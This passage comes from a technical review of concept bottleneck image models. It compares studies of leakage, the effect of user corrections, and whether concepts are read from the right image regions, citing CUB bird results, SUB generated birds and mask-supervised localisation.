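Another test used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species appears against one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. MixCEM scored more than ten points higher than IntCEM, a concept embedding model trained specifically to respond to corrections, when the concept set was reduced and all concepts were corrected. A probabilistic model did better than both with the complete set and no corrections.

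MixCEM doesn't always regain its clean accuracy after corrections if concepts are missing, and it may not help when the image is so poor that even an expert can't recognise the concept. It also depends on the encoder's wrong predictions having low confidence. If the encoder makes a confident prediction for an unfamiliar image, the image-specific information passes through at nearly full strength.

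Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage but acknowledges that it can severely affect corrections when conditions change. She tests the new loss only on unaltered images, so the hybrid's lead over the independent model may not hold on noisy ones. In the earlier experiments, hybrids trained without the loss were among the models that responded poorly to corrections on noisy images.

### Correcting an ordinary network

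If training on corrected values matters so much, a model may not need a concept bottleneck at all. Koh and colleagues had been doubtful, writing that even if some combination of a network's activations predicts a concept, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for doing this in a network already trained without concepts.

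They first use a small labelled dataset to train a probe q, which predicts the concepts from the activations z of one layer. When a user enters concept values c′, the method searches for new activations z′ that minimise

λ L_C(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)

The first term makes the probe's output match the user's correction, and the second keeps the activations close to their original values. The rest of the network then computes a new answer from z′.

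Suppose the layer has two activations, z₁ = 0.2 and z₂ = −0.4, and the probe's logit for "enlarged heart" is 3z₁ + 4z₂. The logit is −1, so the probe gives the concept a probability of 27%. If the user says that the heart is enlarged, the logit has to rise to a target, say 4. The smallest change that achieves this adds 0.6 to z₁ and 0.8 to z₂. A change at right angles to this one wouldn't affect the logit, so the method makes none. Information about the image that the probe doesn't use therefore stays in the layer after the correction, much as it does in a hybrid's side channel.

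The network may not use the direction that the probe found, in which case the edit changes little. Marcinkevičs and colleagues therefore define intervenability as the average drop in loss after a correction, and fine-tune the network to increase intervenability. In the version they use, they train only the layers after the edit, on the edited activations, which is again training on corrected values. Good performance before any correction raises the area under the curve but does not by itself raise intervenability.

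Marcinkevičs and colleagues report that fine-tuning made corrections considerably more effective. On chest x-rays, fine-tuned networks could respond to corrections as well as concept bottleneck models did, and they were more accurate. However, the x-ray task favours corrections because a user who enters all the concepts has nearly given the answer. The network predicts whether the x-ray shows any finding, and the concepts are 13 other attributes from the same reports, mostly specific findings.

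### Where the results conflict

The experiments on joint models with the complete set of 112 bird concepts conflict. Koh and colleagues' joint logit model didn't improve with corrections, and Havasi and colleagues' joint models, trained with values of λ from 0.001 to 1, got worse. Espinosa Zarlenga found that every leaky model improved, though some improved less than the independent one. The results for sequential models also conflict, since Koh and colleagues' bird model improved with corrections and Havasi and colleagues' got worse.

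The way each group chose its models may explain part of this. Koh and colleagues chose λ for task accuracy, as long as concept accuracy stayed high. Espinosa Zarlenga reused settings that the MixCEM researchers had selected by the area under the correction curve, which tends to rule out models that respond badly to corrections. The groups also used different image networks and entered corrections differently. None of the groups tested which of these differences matters.

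Most of the other results are compatible because they concern different conditions. Parisini and colleagues' correlations come from models in which a correction overwrites the leaked information, while Espinosa Zarlenga's best results come from models in which the leaked information remains after a correction. Leakage poisoning affects the second kind of model when the images differ from those it was trained on. A developer who has too few concepts but expects images similar to the training images has good reason to choose a leaky model trained on corrected values. A strict bottleneck is safer if the images may change and the concepts are nearly complete.

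### Corrections from people who make mistakes

All of these experiments used simulated users, usually with perfect labels. Koh and colleagues called their own bird results optimistic because they had assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. They did allow for hidden parts by setting any concept not visible in the photograph to "absent".

The oracle also provides information that a user couldn't. Its bird labels describe the species, so each correction reveals part of the answer. At the agreement rate Saralajew and colleagues found, a crowdworker who filled in all 112 concepts from a photograph would contradict the oracle on about 20. Koh and colleagues' encoders already matched about 97% of the oracle's labels, so a typical worker's corrections would have lowered that percentage.

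The independent model identified 76% of the birds without help. If a crowdworker overwrote every concept, its accuracy would probably fall to 37.5% or lower, since that was the highest accuracy Saralajew and colleagues got from the workers' own marks. A birding expert would do better than a crowdworker, but would still have only one photograph to judge from.

The x-ray oracle has a similar advantage, because some of its values are zeros filled in for patients without arthritis. Entering such a zero gives the model information about the grade that nobody read from the image. Most of the other values come from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but they add that showing this would require careful studies with people.

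*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins et al., 2023) studies users who are unsure. The researchers collected new labels for bird photographs, letting people express how confident they were, and found that training on uncertain labels may help models handle uncertain corrections. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses users who are sometimes wrong. Its model learns when to defer to a person on a concept and when to use its own prediction.

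Leakage could be an advantage with such users. If someone wrongly tells a strict model that a crow has brown wings, only the model's other concepts can offset the mistake. In a leaky model, other information from the photograph can offset it too. But that information would also weaken the effect of a valid correction.

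## Whether concepts are read from the right part of the image

A few crows have white wings. For such a bird, a model that predicts "black wing" from the wing itself would mark the concept as absent, while a model that recognises the crow by its head and fills in a crow's usual attributes would mark it as present. On ordinary photographs, the two models could have the same concept accuracy and leakage scores and respond equally well to corrections. Only the first has spatial grounding, meaning it predicts a concept from the part of the image where the concept appears.

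### Maps of what drives a concept

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output, to check for grounding. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, fades the photograph in from random noise and adds up how strongly the concept value responds to each pixel along the way. They chose bird photographs on which a jointly trained and an independently trained model both predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. Independent training, which they had recommended to counter leakage, made no visible difference to the maps.

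They also doubted their own evidence, writing that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. The paper shows only a few example photographs and gives no overall score.

Alshami and colleagues later calculated one, the energy pointing game. It is the share of a map's positive weight that falls inside the region annotated for the concept. They put the typical score at about 40% on CUB for hard models, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part, although most of the models predicted at least 95% of the concepts correctly. The table gives the range across six models for three ways of making the map:

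| Method | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53–68% | 20–23% | 8–10% |
| Input × Gradient | 22–29% | 11–12% | 5–6% |

The method matters a great deal on CUB, where the ordinary concept bottleneck scores 28% with Grad-CAM and 65% with the guided version. It also changes which model looks best. On CUB, the ranking from Input × Gradient has a correlation of −0.03 with each of the other two rankings, and on Pascal-Part the correlations are −0.37 and −0.26. A developer therefore can't use these scores to determine which of the six models is best grounded.

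Low scores are also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the parts. A map spread evenly over the photograph would score the share of the photograph that the part covers, so 6% is good for a part that covers 1% and no better than chance for one that covers 6%. Small parts lower Grad-CAM's scores further, because it normally works on a coarse grid and some of the weight falls outside the part.

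### Changing the image

Another way to test grounding is to alter the image and see whether the concept value changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that settles whether the concept is present. Changes outside that region shouldn't affect the prediction. They propose three measures:

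- **Locality leakage** is the largest change in a concept's value that an adversary can cause by altering only pixels outside its region. Despite the name, it doesn't measure surplus information.
- **Locality intervention** compares each image with the other images that have the same true value for the concept, and takes the largest difference in the predicted value.
- **Locality masking** blacks out the concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts. A grounded value should change a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

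They first used drawings with one to eight positions, each independently holding a triangle or a square. Every network they compared predicted all the concepts correctly, yet locality leakage was at least 0.4. It exceeded 0.9 in networks with seven layers, so an adversary could almost reverse the prediction for one shape without changing that shape. Among these convolutional networks, depth seemed to affect leakage more than the number of parameters or the area of the image that a unit can draw on. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images all failed to make locality leakage low without reducing accuracy.

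The Oracle Impurity Score did not detect the problem. It stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth because it compares predictions with labels on unaltered images.

However, an adversary's changes don't resemble anything in a real photograph, and the paper's own figures suggest that this measure can mislead. The seven-layer model had the worst possible locality leakage, 1.0, yet masking a shape changed its own concept by 0.50 and masking another shape changed it by only 0.05, as it should. A concept embedding model had a lower locality leakage of 0.72, but the two masks changed its values almost equally, by 0.38 and 0.36. (The table lists these results, although the caption says the researchers skipped the masking test on the drawings.) Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding and probabilistic models partly because of their lower locality leakage, but the masking results give little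 support to that advice.

They also tested masking on CUB and on COCO photographs, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons:

| Model | CUB: own part masked | CUB: other part masked | COCO: own object masked | COCO: other object masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
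| Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The small size of these changes means little by itself, because most concepts are absent from most photographs, and covering a part can't remove a concept that isn't there. The stronger evidence is that it made almost no difference which part of a bird the researchers covered. Even a large mask over the tail hardly changed confident predictions of the tail's colour and shape.

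Saralajew and colleagues avoided the problem of absent concepts by blurring only parts whose concepts were present. This lowered a concept embedding model's concept probabilities by 0.034 on average, just 0.017 more than blurring a random patch did. It also changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Blurring the part therefore affected the model's answer but had little effect on the concept probabilities that a user would check.

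### Why the labels allow it

Concept labels don't record location, so if two concepts usually occur together, an encoder can use the evidence for one to predict the other. In tests on computer-drawn 3D shapes, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, 2023) found that strong correlation between two concepts made models more likely to confuse them.

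Raman and colleagues prove how well such a substitute can work. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly. Call a known concept a clue if, when it has a certain value, it gives the value of an unknown concept with probability at least 1 − α. If there are s clues and each applies to at least a share β of the images, some rule predicts the unknown concept from the clues alone with an error of at most

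α + (1 − β)^s

With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. An encoder could therefore be right about the tail's colour 92% of the time without using any of the tail's pixels. The second term is the chance that no clue applies. It assumes that the clues occur more or less independently, since ten clues that always appear together would help no more than one.

CUB's species-level labels are the worst case for this problem, because a model that recognises the species can get every concept label right. Saralajew and colleagues built a network that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could trace every score to its patch without a saliency map. They counted a concept as correctly located if the distance from the patch to the named part was at most 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box.

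With species-level labels, the network located 80% of head concepts correctly but only 18% of body concepts. It predicted most body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is a good guide to the species. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135.

Correlations between concepts can also be useful. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) finds that corrections improve accuracy more when the concepts are more strongly correlated. The stochastic models described earlier use these correlations when a confirmed yellow primary colour raises the probability of a yellow crown. But there the model draws its conclusion from a fact the user has supplied about the bird. An encoder that infers the wing colour from the head outputs a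 guess as though it were an observation, and for the white-winged crow the guess is wrong.

### Birds with one attribute swapped

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 generated pictures of such exceptions. Each shows one of 33 CUB species with a single attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator prompted for this bird tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures from the same starting noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, their method averages the generator's two predictions where they are similar and keeps them separate where they differ. It averages less as the pictures take shape, and the researchers keep only the first picture.

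They made 500 pictures of each combination and kept the 50 where a vision-language model assigned the highest confidence to the new attribute. People then checked samples, removed unreliable combinations, and judged about 99% of the attributes in the final set to be correct.

Bader and colleagues stress that every concept model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which they treat as chance. That comparison is too harsh on a model that rarely answers "present", and too kind to one that often does. It is more informative to compare how often a model reports the new attribute with how often it reports the one that is gone, since a model that guessed would report both equally often:

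| Model | Reports the new attribute | Reports the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Concept embedding | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Independent, per-image labels | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint, per-image labels | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The two standard models reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one, as one would expect if they recognised the species and gave its usual attributes. Alshami and colleagues ran the same test on six models and found the same pattern in all of them. Those models reported the visible attribute in 28% to 34% of cases and the missing one in 39% to 50%.

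The two papers disagree about concept embedding models. In the later paper's test, the concept embedding model did no better than the others, at 33% and 48%. The earlier paper's model matched only 81% of CUB's species-level labels, compared with 96% for the later paper's, so it may simply have learned the species' attribute lists less well.

Generated pictures also differ from the photographs these models learned from, and that alone could make a model miss a yellow crown. A control with generated birds that have nothing swapped would show how much this matters. But the difference wouldn't easily explain why the models favour the attribute that isn't in the picture. CLIP and similar networks did somewhat better. When they had to choose one attribute from each group, they picked the new one in 39% to 47% of cases and the old one in 18% to 27%. Random choice would give about 9%.

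### When only the background changes

The first such test favoured concept models. Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds, the version of CUB described earlier that changes each species' background between training and testing. An ordinary network, the most accurate model on normal photographs, misidentified the species in 63% of the test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the three concept bottleneck models.

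Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept and appear against different scenes, so the scene is a weaker clue to "black wing" than to "crow". This is plausible, but the background still affected the concept models. Their concept error was about 7%, roughly twice their error on normal photographs.

This result is compatible with the failures above, because the test leaves the bird unchanged. A model that recognises species by their heads and infers the other attributes from the species would pass. The result shows that concept labels can make a model less dependent on the scene, which is useful in practice, but not that the model predicts wing attributes from the wing.

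### Better labels and more varied data

If species-level labels cause the problem, labels for each photograph should reduce it. They only partly did when Saralajew and colleagues retrained their local network on the crowdworkers' marks. The share of body concepts in the right place rose from 18% to 46%, but the share for head concepts fell from 80% to 59%. The shares for tail and leg concepts were still only 8% and 4%. In the swapped-attribute test, per-image labels made models less likely to predict the removed attribute, but also less likely to detect the new one.

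Small patches alone aren't enough, as the head concepts show, and they also reduce accuracy. The 33-pixel network's concept accuracy was 90%, compared with 96% for a network that uses the whole image. A simple classifier could identify 43% of the birds from the 33-pixel network's concept scores, compared with 72% from the whole-image network's. Much of the lost accuracy may have come from recognising the species as a whole, so not all of it is worth keeping.

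More varied data is another option. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict concepts from the right features, in both synthetic and real images, if the labels are accurate and the concepts don't always occur together. When Raman and colleagues trained on half of the concept combinations, locality intervention fell to 0.06 on the drawings and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. It was higher with fewer combinations.

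This evidence is weaker for photographs than for drawings. Removing combinations also removes training images, so part of the benefit may come from having more data. On CUB, a combination of species-level labels is just a species. Two photographs labelled "black wing" also show different wings, so their predictions may differ because of the wing itself.

Where more varied images aren't available, Heidemann and colleagues suggest changing the weights in the training loss, and report promising first results.

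### Showing the model where each concept is

The most effective remedy so far is to mark the concept's location during training. Yan and colleagues give each concept a map with one value for each of 256 positions in the image. The concept's logit is the average of its map:

z_c = average over positions p of [ w_c · F(p) + b_c ]

F(p) holds the image features at position p, and w_c is a learned filter for the concept. Three extra losses use masks that outline each part, which are needed only during training. The first trains the features inside the mask to match their own concept's filter better than any other. The second rewards positive values inside the mask and negative values outside it, weighting the two areas equally so that small parts count. The third uses altered copies of the image, one with the marked region blurred and others with a different region blurred. It lowers the concept's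 value in the first copy and keeps it steady in the others.

Their localisation score draws a window of 90 × 90 pixels around the peak of a concept's Grad-CAM map and counts a hit if the window touches the right part:

| Dataset | Best of 12 other models | Their model, no mask losses | Their model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) | 56.0% | 39.9% | 83.2% |
| Objects and animals (Pascal-Part) | 59.5% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
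| Monuments (MonuMAI) | 64.5% | 49.2% | 91.0% |
| Drawn birds (FunnyBirds) | 88.2% | 33.2% | 99.4% |
| CUB | 56.2% | 17.8% | 98.4% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 91.3% | 64.8% | 99.9% |

The mask losses changed task accuracy by less than two percentage points on every dataset, so accuracy was almost no help in telling whether the concepts were read from the right place. With concept labels and masks for only 5% of the training images, the model still beat the best of the others on all six datasets, by 3 to 29 points. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026), which assigns each bird attribute to one body part in advance, needs even fewer annotated images. With part locations for well under 1% of the training images, it reached about three quarters of the pointing accuracy it had with part locations for all the images.

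The score is lenient, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, because a peak beside the part still counts if it falls within the window, which covers about 16% of the image. The test also favours their model because, for this design, Grad-CAM shows the positive part of the same map that was trained with the masks. Even when a map peaks on the wing, the features there can carry information from the head, because the underlying network mixes information between positions.

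They therefore also removed the marked regions from test images, using a different method from the one in training. This lowered the concept's value by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while removing other regions lowered it by at most 0.21. When the model was trained without the third loss, removing the marked regions lowered the value by only 0.10 to 0.84. The full model depends strongly on the right region for some datasets, but only slightly for at least one.

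A model can also find the right part and still misjudge whether the concept is present. On CUB, the window touched the named part 98% of the time, but the model's average precision was only 32%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks photographs with a concept above those without it. The best of the other models had almost the same precision, and noisy labels may explain much of the low figure.
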